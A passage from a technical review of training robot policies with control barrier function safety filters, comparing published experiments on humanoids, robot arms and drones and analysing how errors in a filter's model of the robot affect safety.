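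In the table, the first number is the success rate for single throws, and the second is the rate for repeated throws, with the robot walking back to its place in between.

| Information about the ball | No barrier | Body-part penalty | Joint penalties | Joint penalties, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position and velocity | 98% / 96% | 88% / 93% | 96% / 95% | 99% / 98% |
| Fixed head camera | 86% / 86% | 90% / 89% | 83% / 76% | 97% / 90% |
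| Camera that follows the ball | 96% / 92% | 95% / 94% | 91% / 90% | 97% / 95% |

With the filter off, the joint penalties never improved on the plain reward. They hurt performance most with the fixed camera, where the ball was often out of view or only a few pixels wide. The researchers suspect that the policy could not connect the penalties to anything it observed, and so learned worse ways of dodging. Keeping the ball in view raised success on repeated throws from 76% to 90%, which supports this explanation, as do the humanoid results of Mohnot and colleagues.

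The simpler body-part penalty helped by only three or four points with the fixed camera, and it lowered the success rate when the policy had exact information about the ball. Adding a filter at deployment gave the best result in every row. However, the filter always received the ball's exact position and velocity, even when the policy had only a camera, so part of its advantage came from better information. Using the filter on the real robot would require accurate tracking of the ball.

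The hardware test used the policy trained with the body-part penalty and the fixed camera, with no filter running. The G1 dodged 19 of 20 balls thrown by hand. With so few throws, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 75% to nearly 100%. No policy trained without a barrier was tested this way, so the result confirms that the skill transfers to the real robot, but not that the barrier was necessary for it.

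### Filtering footholds

Both G1 studies apply their barriers continuously, but Paredes and Hereid (2026), in *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction*, apply theirs once per step, while the robot can still change where its foot will land. Their policy for a simulated Digit humanoid outputs the next foothold and the torso pitch. A separate controller running at 1,000 Hz computes the joint torques from these outputs, so it can act on a corrected foothold directly.

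The filter's reduced-order model treats the body as an inverted pendulum of constant height H, with the supporting foot as its pivot. Let p be the sideways distance from the foot to the body's centre of mass, and s the sideways speed. The pendulum's orbital energy is

E = s²/2 − (g/2H) p²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. During normal walking, the body sways towards the supporting foot and back again, and E is negative. If a push makes E positive while the body is moving towards the foot, the body carries on past it. The other leg then has to cross over to catch the fall, and the legs can collide.

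For a centre of mass 0.9 m above the ground, the limit on s is 3.3 times p. A body 10 cm to the side of the foot can therefore turn back only if it approaches at less than 0.33 m/s. The robot can restore its balance with the next foothold. If the body is moving sideways at 0.4 m/s when the foot lands, the foot must land at least 12 cm to the side of the centre of mass.

A second barrier keeps the feet at least 8 cm apart sideways. With B as the distance beyond that minimum, the condition is

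B at the next footfall ≥ (1 − γ) × B now

If γ were 0.5 and the feet landed 20 cm apart, the next step could bring them no closer than 14 cm. The model predicts the next footfall from a simple formula, so the program finds the nearest safe foothold without a solver.

During training, Paredes and Hereid penalized footholds that would break the conditions but did not correct them. They used the filter only after this penalty-only training, so their tests include the post-hoc filtering that the CBF-RL ablation left out. The two policies used the same network, algorithm and task, and differed only in the safety penalty.

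In the test, the commanded speed rose from zero to 1.2 m/s. Every 3 s, forces of 300 N forward and 300 N sideways pushed the robot for 0.4 s. The researchers added up how far the feet landed inside the 8 cm limit and divided each total by the worst total.

| Training | Violations, filter off | Violations, filter on |
|---|---|---|
| No safety penalty | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Safety penalty | 0.13 | 0 |

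The policy trained without the penalty walked with its feet close to the limit. Adding the filter corrected its commands, but the lower-level controller did not always place the foot exactly where the filter specified, and this close to the limit, small errors caused violations. The penalized policy took wider steps, which left enough margin for these errors. It probably learned to do this because random variation during training made footholds near the limit more likely to be penalized.

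Combining the penalty and the filter was safest, but the robot's sideways velocity swung more widely after each push and took longer to settle. All four results come from a single simulated trial per policy, on flat ground with a fixed step time of 0.35 s, so the large difference between no protection and any protection is more credible than the ranking of 0.13 against 0.23.

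## Robot arms trained with the filter in the loop

An arm bolted to a table cannot fall over, so a badly timed correction usually does less harm than it would to a walking robot. But arms have to touch things, often with people nearby, whereas most barriers are designed to keep the robot at a distance. Researchers have trained arms with a safeguard in the loop since 2017, but few of these safeguards were CBF filters, and even fewer studies tested the finished policy without its safeguard.

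### Limits, people and contact

Muraccioli and colleagues used a single quadratic program to enforce two routine constraints on the Kinova arm, joint limits and self-collision avoidance. A seven-joint arm has 14 position limits alone, so the closed-form solution for one constraint is rarely enough.

People are harder to handle, because the distance to a person can shrink while the arm stands still. If a hand is 0.3 m from the gripper and approaching at 1 m/s, a barrier with α = 2 per second lets the distance fall at no more than 0.6 m/s, so the gripper has to retreat at 0.4 m/s or faster. The filter therefore also needs the hand's velocity. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of velocity information on a simulated point robot with a hand-designed controller and a safeguard closely related to a CBF filter. Ten obstacles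 circled at up to half the robot's top speed. The robot reached its target without a collision in every run when given the obstacles' exact velocities, in 93% of runs when it estimated the velocities from noisy positions, and in 55% when it treated the obstacles as stationary.

When a task requires contact, a distance barrier can make it impossible. Suppose a gripper has to press a bearing into a housing, and h is the distance between the bearing and the housing. Like the gripper approaching the wall in the earlier example, the bearing slows down as it gets closer and never touches the housing. The designer can exempt this pair from the barrier, but then nothing limits how hard the arm pushes.

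A barrier on force is one alternative. Let h be the maximum permitted force minus the measured force F, and suppose that the force rises by 10 N for every millimetre the gripper advances after contact. With a maximum of 50 N, the barrier condition becomes

speed ≤ α (50 − F)/10

With α = 2, the gripper may advance at up to 10 mm/s when it first touches the housing and up to 2 mm/s when the force reaches 40 N. Before contact, moving the gripper does not change the force, so this barrier does not limit the approach speed. A gripper arriving at 0.5 m/s could advance 10 mm in one 0.02 s control step and produce 100 N. The filter therefore also needs a speed limit near the housing.

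Held objects make it harder to choose which contacts to exempt from the filter. *VLPSA* (2026) describes a CBF filter that protects the whole arm and, after a grasp, the object in the gripper. This stops the arm from knocking a carried part against a shelf, but during assembly the filter would have to allow contact between that part and its socket. Grasping in clutter raises a similar problem. Beaudin and colleagues point out that replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one keeps an arm close to collision.

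### OptLayer and the velocity damper

The early system most like a CBF filter does not use the name. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, added a quadratic program to the end of a policy network for a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. The policy proposed a small change in each joint angle, and the program found the nearest change that satisfied 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints. The collision constraints came from an older technique called a velocity damper:

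dd/dt ≥ −ξ (d − d_min)/(d_on − d_min)

Here d is the distance to an obstacle, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, d_on is the distance at which the constraint switches on, and ξ is a speed. If h = d − d_min, the constraint is the barrier condition with α = ξ/(d_on − d_min). For example, if d_min is 5 cm, d_on is 15 cm and ξ is 0.2 m/s, then α is 2 per second. Unlike an ordinary CBF condition, the damper has no effect beyond d_on.

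Pham and colleagues first showed why a collision penalty alone was unsatisfactory. They trained a simulated two-joint arm, without a filter, to reach targets near an obstacle. The arm never learned to avoid the obstacle when the penalty was 20 per collision, and at 1,000 it learned to stay near its starting position and ignore the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 gave similar rewards, but the larger one halved the number of collisions.

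They then compared four ways of training the simulated UR5 to reach a target past a floating obstacle. The learning algorithm was trust region policy optimization, an on-policy predecessor of PPO. Each version trained for 7,000 episodes, and the table shows how long each took to reach an average reward of 700.

| Executed action | Action used for learning | Episodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Proposed | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
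| Corrected | Proposed | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Corrected | Corrected | never reached | – |
| Corrected | Proposed with a penalty, then corrected | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

No version that executed corrected actions had a collision. The version that learned only from corrected actions never learned to reach. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because on-policy methods need to learn from the action the policy sampled, which fits the earlier argument.

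The fastest version updated the network twice. The first update used the proposed action and reduced the reward by the amount that action broke the constraints. The second used the corrected action with the full reward. Markgraf and colleagues list this two-step update as one remedy for action aliasing. No version used the penalty without the second update, so the experiment cannot show whether the penalty or the second update made learning faster. Pham and colleagues also report only one episode count per version, with no spread between runs.

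On the real arm, the policy trained without OptLayer reached a target behind a balloon but knocked the balloon over. The fastest version trained with OptLayer, which was still running, reached the target without touching the balloon. The two policies differed in both training and deployment, so adding OptLayer to the first policy at deployment might also have kept the arm from knocking the balloon over. The researchers did not test the second policy without OptLayer.

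The arm also learned a simpler task, reaching a fixed target beside a cake, from scratch on the hardware. It trained for six hours without hitting the cake. After each attempt it retraced its path back to the starting position, because a direct return could have caused a collision.

### Training near a person

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) uses a different definition of safety. A person can always walk into a robot, so the paper's shield guarantees only that the arm has stopped before a person could touch it. The shield uses reachability analysis, not a CBF. It lets the arm continue only while the arm can still stop in time, as does PACS, the braking filter that Römer and colleagues later tested on a Franka arm. The shield repeats this check every 4 milliseconds.

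The guarantee assumes that no part of the person's body moves faster than 2 m/s. With the braking limits in the study, a joint turning at its top speed needs about 0.23 seconds to stop, during which the person's hand could travel 45 cm. The arm must therefore begin braking while the person is still well out of reach.

The researchers trained a simulated six-joint arm with SAC while an animated person, based on motion-capture data, walked up to the table and worked there. The policy chose a new joint target every 0.2 seconds and lost one point per step until it reached the goal. Any collision ended the episode, even if the person touched the arm while it was stationary.

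With random goals, the shield made training safe but did not raise the success rate. Policies trained with and without it both reached about 65% of their goals, and the policy trained without it learned slightly faster. The unshielded arm collided dangerously with the person in about 20% of episodes, while the shielded arm never did. About 10% of shielded episodes ended when the person walked into the stopped arm, and another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way.

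The second experiment placed the person on the shortest path. The unshielded arm collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% during the second half, and it never learned to reach the goal. The shielded arm learned to go around the person. Collisions probably ended the unshielded episodes before the policy could discover a detour, whereas the shielded arm stopped and could try another direction. The shielded policy also lost a point for each step it waited, so it had a reason to find a detour even without a correction penalty.

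Thumm and Althoff report that a large collision penalty did not fix the unshielded policy. They did not test the shielded policy without its shield or the unshielded policy with one, so the experiment shows an advantage during training but does not measure how much the shielded policy depends on its shield.

### Air hockey on the constraint manifold

Liu and colleagues trained a KUKA iiwa arm with seven joints to hit an air hockey puck into the opposite goal. The arm's 21 constraints covered joint positions, the edges of the table, and the heights of the arm's tip, elbow and shoulder. None of them involved the puck, so the arm was free to hit it.

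Their method, ATACOM, does not wait for an unsafe proposal and then correct it. It rewrites each limit k(s) ≤ 0 on the state s as an equation,

k(s) + μ = 0

where the slack variable μ ≥ 0 measures how much room is left. The pairs of s and μ that satisfy the equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. ATACOM treats the policy's output as a direction along this surface and makes the slack change more slowly as it approaches zero. Every output therefore corresponds to a safe motion, provided that the model is accurate and the controller runs fast enough.

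In the wall example, ATACOM would scale down the gripper's speed towards the wall as it gets closer. If the scale at 0.10 m from the wall is one fifth, proposals of 0.5 and 1 m/s become 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. A CBF filter with α = 2 would turn both into 0.2 m/s. ATACOM avoids this kind of action aliasing, but it also slows proposals that were already safe. In tests with a point robot, the setting that slowed the robot most prevented it from reaching its target in time. Settings that distorted the actions less gave better results but needed a higher control frequency, much as a large α does.

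ATACOM shares its mathematics with CBFs and uses the same second-order construction for position limits. When no action satisfies all the constraints, ATACOM computes a least-squares compromise, whereas an ordinary CBF program has no solution. Liu and colleagues compared the two directly only on a simulated Crazyflie drone, where ATACOM was safer and handled disturbances better.

The air hockey policy was first trained in simulation with SAC for 3 million steps. When the safeguard's model was accurate, about 0.1% of training episodes included a violation, mainly because of the 50 Hz control rate and tracking errors. The finished policy scored on 87% of attempts in simulation but only 12% on the real table, where the arm and the puck moved differently. A conventional planner scored on 30%.

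The researchers then continued training on the real arm for 3,000 episodes, which took about 24 hours, while a second arm replaced the puck after each shot. They retrained only the critic during the first 100 episodes, because its estimates from simulation were badly wrong. After 500 episodes the policy was still worse than at the start, but by the end it scored on 71% of attempts. The largest violations in the evaluations stayed close to zero. The puck's average speed stayed at 0.97 m/s, so the gain came from better aim. The planner's average was 1.23 m/s.

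This is good evidence that an arm can learn a contact task on hardware with a safeguard in place. But a brief strike against a light puck is much easier to exempt from the constraints than sustained pressure on a bearing. The usual test for filter dependence also makes little sense here, because the policy learned to produce outputs for ATACOM to convert, and without that conversion the same outputs would produce different speeds.

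### Learning the filter instead of the policy

Other researchers leave the policy alone and use learning to improve the filter. In *Reinforcement Learning-Enhanced Control Barrier Functions for Robot Manipulators*, McIlvanna, Nguyen Minh and colleagues (2022) did this with an exponential CBF on a simulated UR10 arm. Despite the title, the arm followed a fixed path under a hand-designed controller. The learning concerned only the two gains in the barrier condition:

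d²h/dt² + κ₂ dh/dt + κ₁h ≥ 0

The researchers simulated many combinations of gains and obstacle sizes and scored each run by its control effort and its distance from the intended path. The simulations took about ten hours. They then trained a small network on the best results to predict gains from obstacle size, and with it the arm avoided obstacles of two sizes. Their reinforcement learning agent, which they had tested on only one obstacle size, was a simple search rule that raised the gains until the scores began to fall.

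The work still shows that the filter needs careful tuning. Gains that took the arm safely around a small obstacle caused a collision with a larger one, while other gains made the arm stop in front of the obstacle. The exponential CBF in its usual form needs two real, positive rates whose sum is κ₂ and whose product is κ₁, which requires κ₂² ≥ 4κ₁. The search started with both gains at 1, which violates this condition, so a collision at such a setting would not contradict the theory. The filter also tended to avoid obstacles by moving the wrist, which changed the gripper's orientation, so the researchers stopped it from correcting the three wrist joints.

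On robot hands, losing contact can be the safety violation. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a 16-joint LEAP hand to move objects such as a lightbulb and a wineglass between its fingers. They trained the task policy in simulation, froze it, and trained a second network as a filter that adds corrections to prevent drops. This filter is not a CBF and has no formal guarantee. They say existing CBF filters for grasping and in-hand manipulation rely on simplified models.

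In tests on the real hand, the policy that received the object's position from motion capture reached 95.2% of its goals without the filter and 91.5% with it, but dropped the object only 4 times with the filter, compared with 16 without it. For the policy that used only a wrist camera, the filter reduced drops from 88 to 46. These results measure post-hoc filtering because the policy had never trained with the filter, although the filter had adapted to the policy.

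### Missing comparisons

Recent work on vision-language-action models also mostly adds CBF filters after training. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier such filters as working at run time. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) filters a whole chunk of actions at once, after the policy has produced it, so that an arm placing a bowl on a plate goes around a fragile bottle. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their models for use with a CBF filter, but on human demonstrations, with the filter off. They describe SafeVLA, which fine-tunes a model with safe reinforcement learning on dangerous situations but imposes no hard constraint at deployment. For dexterous hands, *MDPO* (2026) reports that training usually handles safety by penalizing the reward or ending the episode early.

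| Source | Safeguard | Safeguard on while the policy trained | Same policy tested without it | Contact in the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Velocity damper, equivalent to a CBF near obstacles | yes | no | no |
| Thumm and Althoff | Reachability and braking | yes | no | no |
| Liu and colleagues | Constraint manifold | yes | no | striking a puck |
| McIlvanna and colleagues | CBF | no learned policy | – | no |
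| Chuang and colleagues | Learned corrections | no | yes | holding an object |
| Huang and colleagues | CBF | no | yes | grasping, closing a drawer |

The three studies that kept the safeguard on during training never tested the same policy without it. They report rewards, success and collisions or violations, but not whether the safeguard intervened less as training progressed. ATACOM converts every action, so counting its interventions would mean little.

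Manipulation has no equivalent of the point-robot ablation by Yang and colleagues, which separated the effects of the filter and the safety reward, or of the drone experiments that varied the penalty weight. For the bearing task, such an experiment would train policies with and without a force barrier and a correction penalty, then measure insertion success and peak force with the filter on and off. It would also need policies that got the filter only after training, because an arm that presses gently with the filter on may have learned to do so, or the filter may be limiting its force.

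## When the filter's model of the robot is wrong

A filter protects a robot only as well as its model predicts the robot's motion, and the model may leave out a payload, worn brakes or wind. The resulting error can make the filter too permissive, so that the robot crosses its safety limit, or too cautious, so that the robot loses reward by stopping short of places it could safely reach. An error can also leave the filter's optimization problem with no solution. Even if the model is accurate, the filter at deployment may differ from the one used in training, in which case the policy has adapted to the wrong corrections.

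Many of these errors don't appear in simulation, because the filter and the simulator often share a model. The H1 filter allowed joint velocity violations on the real robot but not in simulation, and the drone filter's predictions were much less accurate on hardware than in simulation. Muraccioli and colleagues trained the H1's policy on the same imperfect model that the filter used, so the policy could not learn to compensate for the filter's errors.

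### How far a constant error moves the limit

Suppose the filter predicts that h will change at the rate ∇h·v, but a disturbance makes h fall faster than that by up to a constant δ. The filter still enforces ∇h·v ≥ −αh, so the real robot satisfies only

dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ

Now define z = h + δ/α. Since δ/α is constant, z changes at the same rate as h, and the inequality becomes dz/dt ≥ −αz. This is the original barrier condition with z in place of h, so z never falls below z(0)e^(−αt). Written in terms of h, the result is

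h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt) − (δ/α)(1 − e^(−αt))

The filter therefore still confines the robot, but to a larger set, whose boundary is at h = −δ/α. Control theorists call this property input-to-state safety.

In one example, the gripper starts 0.10 m from the wall with α = 2 per second, and an unmodelled drift of 0.04 m/s carries it towards the wall. If the policy always pushes towards the wall, the gripper reaches h = 0 after 0.9 seconds and would settle 0.04/2 = 0.02 m beyond it, where the filter commands a retreat at 0.04 m/s that exactly cancels the drift. The gripper therefore hits the wall if h = 0 is the wall itself, but stops 1 cm short if the designer has placed the barrier 3 cm in front of the wall.

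A policy that keeps its own margin can avoid the violation only if it corrects for the drift. The table shows where the gripper settles under four policies with the same filter.

| What the policy proposes | Final position |
|---|---|
| Always 0.5 m/s towards the wall | 2 cm past the barrier |
| Exactly the speed the filter allows, 2h | 2 cm past the barrier |
| Slow to a stop at 5 cm, then propose zero speed | 2 cm past the barrier |
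| Steer towards a point 5 cm from the barrier, at 2(h − 0.05) | 3 cm inside the barrier |

The third policy proposes no motion while the drift carries the gripper through its margin, even though the policy looks cautious. The fourth proposes retreating whenever the gripper comes closer than 5 cm, so it loses 2 cm of margin to the drift and the filter never intervenes.

Raising α to 5 would reduce the overshoot to 0.8 cm, but the control time step and the lower-level controller restrict how far a designer can raise it. For limits with relative degree two, Muraccioli and colleagues give a bound proportional to δ/(α₁α₂), where δ is now an unmodelled acceleration. With α₁ and α₂ both at 2 per second, an extra 0.2 m/s² towards the wall moves the resting point 5 cm past the barrier. In their filter, δ is the error in the observer's torque estimate divided by the robot's inertia. An error of 1 Nm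 on a joint with an inertia of 0.2 kg m² produces 5 rad/s². At a rate of λ = 10 per second, the joint could exceed its velocity limit by 0.5 rad/s.

If the gripper moves 50% faster than commanded but doesn't drift, it never crosses the barrier in continuous time, because the error shrinks to zero along with the command. The filter's speed limit of 2h becomes an actual speed of 3h, as if α were 3, so the gripper gets from 10 cm to 1 cm in 0.77 seconds instead of 1.15. In a digital controller, however, the extra speed also multiplies αΔt by 1.5. With α = 40 and a time step of 0.02 s, αΔt rises from 0.8 to 1.2, and the gripper overshoots the barrier.

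### Misjudged brakes

Model errors matter more when the robot needs distance to stop. Suppose the barrier compares the distance to the wall with the stopping distance, speed²/(2 × deceleration). At 1 m/s, a filter that assumes a deceleration of 4 m/s² calculates a stopping distance of 12.5 cm. If the robot can manage only 3 m/s², it needs 16.7 cm. A robot that starts braking at 12.5 cm hits the wall at 0.5 m/s.

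The same error soon leaves the filter without a solution. After one 0.02 s step of braking at 3 m/s², stopping before the wall would require braking at 4.2 m/s², more than the 4 m/s² maximum in the filter's model. If the filter's fallback is to relax its constraint as little as possible, the robot keeps braking as hard as it can. If the fallback is to apply the policy's action unchanged, a policy that always pushes toward the wall will drive the robot into it.

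An overcautious model can cause a false alarm of the same kind. Suppose a push leaves the robot 15 cm from the wall, moving toward it at 1 m/s. A robot that can brake at 4 m/s² can still stop, but a filter that assumes 3 m/s² finds no safe action, so the fallback takes over.

The stopping-distance error grows with the square of the speed. At 0.5 m/s it is only about 1 cm, so a policy that has learned to approach slowly needs less margin for the same braking error.

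### What the policy learns from a wrong model

A policy that relies on the filter is more exposed to the filter's errors because it keeps the robot at the filter's limit. If that limit is 2 cm too far out, the robot goes 2 cm too far. A policy that stays well inside the limit may never reach the region where the error matters. In Paredes and Hereid's simulations of the Digit humanoid, for example, the lower-level controller placed the feet slightly off target, and with the filter on, only the policy trained without a safety penalty broke the limit on foot spacing.

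A correction penalty doesn't necessarily train the policy to keep such a margin. It compares the proposed speed with the filter's condition, and a policy that proposes exactly 2h satisfies that condition all the way to the robot's resting point 2 cm past the barrier. The penalty is then zero, so it provides no training signal to change the policy. Removing the filter afterwards wouldn't help, because the policy itself proposes the speeds that led to the violation.

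A penalty for actual violations can correct this, but only if the simulator includes the drift. The penalty is always zero with an accurate filter, but with a permissive one the robot crosses the real limit during training and loses reward. The policy can then learn the margin that the filter lacks. The random velocities that Yang and colleagues added in training average out to zero, so they test robustness to noise more than to a steady drift.

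Errors in the other direction make the policy unnecessarily cautious. If the filter allows for a drift of 0.2 m/s that doesn't exist, it stops the gripper 10 cm from the wall. A policy trained with that filter cannot reach an object 5 cm from the wall, so it never receives the reward for reaching it. When an engineer later corrects the filter, the robot can reach the object, but the policy has no experience of doing so. The optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues doesn't cover this loss, since it assumes a filter that leaves every safe action unchanged.

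### When the filter changes after training

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when the obstacles in the filter change between training and deployment. They used SAC to train a simulated wheeled robot to drive past obstacles to a goal, with a CBF filter correcting its actions. They then tested the policy on 200 new layouts without retraining.

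The policy trained with a filter for the old obstacles reached the goal in only 17% of the new layouts, while a policy trained with neither obstacles nor a filter reached it in 81%. The first policy's critic had learned low values around the old obstacles, and these values had shaped the policy.

Emam and colleagues then changed how the critic learns. The filter still corrected every action during training, but the value of the next state was estimated using the policy's unfiltered proposal. An earlier section described mixing executed actions with unfiltered proposals as a source of error, but here it was done deliberately, to make the critic value each state as if the obstacles were not there. Success on the new layouts rose to 63%. For a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, the corresponding rates were 52% with the ordinary critic, 69% with the modified one and 87% after training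 without obstacles or a filter.

This method suits tasks where the filter alone can get the robot around an obstacle. The critic no longer reflects where the robot will need a detour, so the robot may drive straight at a wide obstacle and stall in front of it.

### Robust barriers with a learned disturbance

A designer who knows only a range for the disturbance can make the filter safe for the whole range. If the drift towards the wall is at most D, the robust condition is

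commanded speed towards the wall + D ≤ αh

With α = 2 and D = 0.04 m/s, the drifting gripper stops at the barrier instead of 2 cm past it. Without the drift, it stops 2 cm short. Allowing for a larger range of errors protects against more of them but keeps the robot further from the barrier, so the range should be as narrow as possible while still containing the true value.

Emam and colleagues estimate the range of disturbances with Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict both a value and its uncertainty. After each movement, the program subtracts the motion predicted by the filter's model of the robot from the measured motion, and the Gaussian processes learn how this difference depends on the state. The filter then allows for every disturbance within a chosen number of standard deviations of the prediction, where two standard deviations give about 95% confidence. Because the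 barrier condition is linear in the disturbance, the filter has to check only the corners of this range. The range has 2ⁿ corners for a robot with n state variables, so the method needs much more computation for robots with many joints.

Suppose the model correctly predicts a drift of 0.04 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.03 m/s. With a margin of two standard deviations, the filter has to allow for a drift of up to 0.10 m/s, and the gripper stops 3 cm from the barrier. Once more data have reduced the standard deviation to 0.005 m/s, the gripper stops 0.5 cm away. The filter therefore keeps changing while the policy trains, but the optimality theorem assumes that the filter stays the same.

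In the wheeled robot task, an unmodelled disturbance imitated a slope. In a second task, the policy drove the fourth of five cars in a lane, and the other cars accelerated 10% harder than the model predicted. The researchers report no safety violations in either task. But every filter in these comparisons included the robust condition, so the experiments don't show how often an ordinary CBF filter would have failed under the same disturbances.

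If no action satisfies the condition, their filter relaxes it with a slack variable that has a large penalty in the optimization. The filter then always returns an action, but it no longer guarantees safety. A robust filter may need to relax its constraints more often than an ordinary one because it requires more from the same motors.

### Estimating the disturbance as it happens

A disturbance observer estimates the current disturbance directly instead of learning how it varies from state to state. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, combine one with a CBF filter. A small program predicts the robot's next state from the model and the latest disturbance estimate. It compares this with the measured state and updates the estimate:

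new estimate = a/(e^(aT) − 1) × (measured state − predicted state)

Here T is the time between updates and a is a positive constant. When T is short, the factor is close to 1/T. If the drifting gripper ends up 0.04 mm closer to the wall than predicted after one millisecond, the observer estimates a drift of 0.04 m/s. The calculation also amplifies sensor noise. A position error of 0.1 mm over the same millisecond would look like a drift of 0.1 m/s, so noise limits how short T can be.

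The filter adds the estimate to its prediction, along with a margin for the estimate's remaining error. With a margin of 0.005 m/s and a correct estimate, the gripper stops 2.5 mm short of the barrier. The researchers derive a bound on the remaining error from the size of the disturbance and how sharply it can vary between states. They find that this bound can be much too cautious and suggest choosing a tighter one from simulations. The guarantee would then depend on how well those simulations cover the real disturbances.

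They trained policies with SAC on two simulated robots and compared their observer-based filter with the Gaussian process filter from an early method for training with a CBF in the loop. On the first robot, a wheeled vehicle on slippery ground, the observer-based filter prevented every violation. With the Gaussian process filter, the violation rate was 12% in the first 50 of 200 training episodes and reached zero only in the last 50.

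The second robot was a drone that moved in a vertical plane. It had to follow a path inside a circle of radius 0.85 m, despite air resistance and motor friction that the model left out. The table gives its violation rates during training.

| Training episodes | Observer | Gaussian process | Gaussian process, pre-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 15.8% | 91.4% | 30.8% |
| 501–1,000 | 2.6% | 79.6% | 22.8% |
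| 1,001–1,500 | 0.2% | 59.8% | 20.0% |
| 1,501–2,000 | 0.0% | 40.4% | 7.8% |

The observer's estimates were within 5% of the true disturbance from the start, yet the drone had a violation rate of 15.8% in the first 500 episodes. Cheng and colleagues explain that their barrier may not be a valid CBF given the rotors' thrust limits. A good estimate of the disturbance doesn't help if the motors are too weak to counter it. Violations probably fell later because the policy could learn to avoid states where the filter couldn't keep the drone safe.

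The comparison may also make the observer look better than it is. According to Cheng and colleagues, the earlier method calculates the Gaussian process's error margin incorrectly, which can make the margin too small when data are scarce. A corrected margin would probably prevent more violations but make the filter more cautious early in training. The researchers consider this early caution a central weakness of filters that learn a model, because it stops the policy from exploring.

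### Training with a deliberately wrong model

Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2024), in *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning*, come closest to a direct test of filter-aware training with a wrong model. They used two simulated robots from the Safety Gym benchmark, a point robot and a two-wheeled car, introduced 50% errors into the filter's equations of motion, and added wind that constantly changed direction. They trained the policies with a version of PPO that adjusts a penalty for violations to meet a target of 25 steps with violations out of 2,000.

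The researchers compared five versions: no filter, an ordinary CBF filter, a filter with a disturbance observer, a filter with a neural network that learned the model's error, and a filter with both. Without a filter, the point robot's reward stayed negative. The ordinary filter improved the reward despite its wrong model, but the policies were still inefficient. Adding either the observer or the network raised the reward further, and adding both raised it the most. The network can learn errors that depend on the robot's state, so the observer only has to track the remaining errors, such as those caused by wind.

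These results suggest that training with even a poor filter can be better than training with none, and that a more accurate filter lets the policy learn more. But the published algorithm stores the executed action for learning, whereas PPO needs the action the policy proposed. Policies that the filter corrected often may have learned badly partly because of this mismatch, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wrong model.

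The researchers also trained a small F1/10 racing car. It first learned in simulation to drive between two points without hitting the walls. It then trained for ten minutes in a real arena 4.2 m square, with a forbidden circle of radius 0.8 m in the middle. Trip times in the table are averages over the last five minutes.

| Filter | Time per trip | Steps in violation per trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.42 s | 146.1 |
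| Learned model error | 3.42 s | 7.33 |
| Disturbance observer | 3.47 s | 2.60 |
| Both | 3.37 s | 2.07 |

With a filter, the car was faster and much safer. There were far fewer violations with the observer than with the learned model alone, and combining the two brought only a small further gain. The hardware test left out the ordinary CBF filter, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from compensating for the model's errors.

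### Learning corrections to the constraints

The simplest observers estimate the total disturbance but not how the next command will change it. If a robot is twice as heavy as its model, each newton of force produces half the predicted acceleration, so the error depends on the command. Choi, Castañeda and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, train a network to correct for this in the barrier condition itself. For a foot position limit, the corrected prediction is

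d²h/dt² = model's prediction + b(x) + a(x)·μ

Here x is the robot's state and μ is the control input. The network outputs an offset, b, and a term, a, that corrects the effect of μ. Its reward depends on how closely the corrected prediction matches the value measured in simulation. The network also corrects the constraints that keep the robot stable and prevent its feet from slipping.

The researchers tested the method on a simulation of RABBIT, a 32 kg two-legged robot that walks in a vertical plane. They doubled the mass and inertia of every link without changing the filter's model. The robot had to walk over randomly spaced stepping stones, landing each foot within a 5 cm range. With the uncorrected filter, the robot missed this range after an average of 5.6 steps. With the learned corrections, it completed a 20-step run, landing every foot on its stone and staying within the friction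 limit.

The learned corrections have a limited range. On a robot with the original link masses, they worked with an extra 43 to 72 kg on the torso, but Choi and colleagues report no such success on the stones with lighter loads. A correction trained for a heavy robot may be wrong for a light one. The method also needs the uncorrected controller to keep the robot upright long enough to collect data. When the real robot had 70% of the modelled mass, the uncorrected controller failed after one step, but training still succeeded. At 50%, the controller failed after 0.06 seconds and training failed.

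In this study, a hand-designed controller made the robot walk and learning improved only the filter, so the study doesn't show how a learned walking policy adapts to an inaccurate filter. Other methods learn the model and the policy together. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes one used on a quadrotor and a brushbot, a small robot that moves by vibrating on brushes. This method updates its model of the robot's motion during training and uses that model in the barrier condition.

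### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains a policy with an accurate filter, deploys it with a filter whose model of the robot is deliberately wrong, and compares it with policies trained in other ways. Kalaria and colleagues did not swap the filters after training, and Emam and colleagues changed the obstacles but not the robot's motion. Haroon and colleagues found that their cart-pole policy triggered its backup controller far more often on a lighter system, which shows that a policy's need for a filter can rise sharply when the robot changes. But they did not compare training methods with a filter whose predictions were wrong.

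A direct test could use a walking robot that follows velocity commands and an arm that reaches past obstacles. Researchers would train policies with a filter, a penalty, both or neither, in a simulator that matches the filter's model. They would then keep that model fixed and change the robot in small steps, for example by adding a steady drift, weakening the brakes or putting an unmodelled load in the gripper. They would also need changes in the opposite direction, such as stronger brakes, to measure how much excess caution hurts performance. For each change, they would record how far the robot crosses its limit, how often it completes the task, and how often the filter intervenes or finds no solution.

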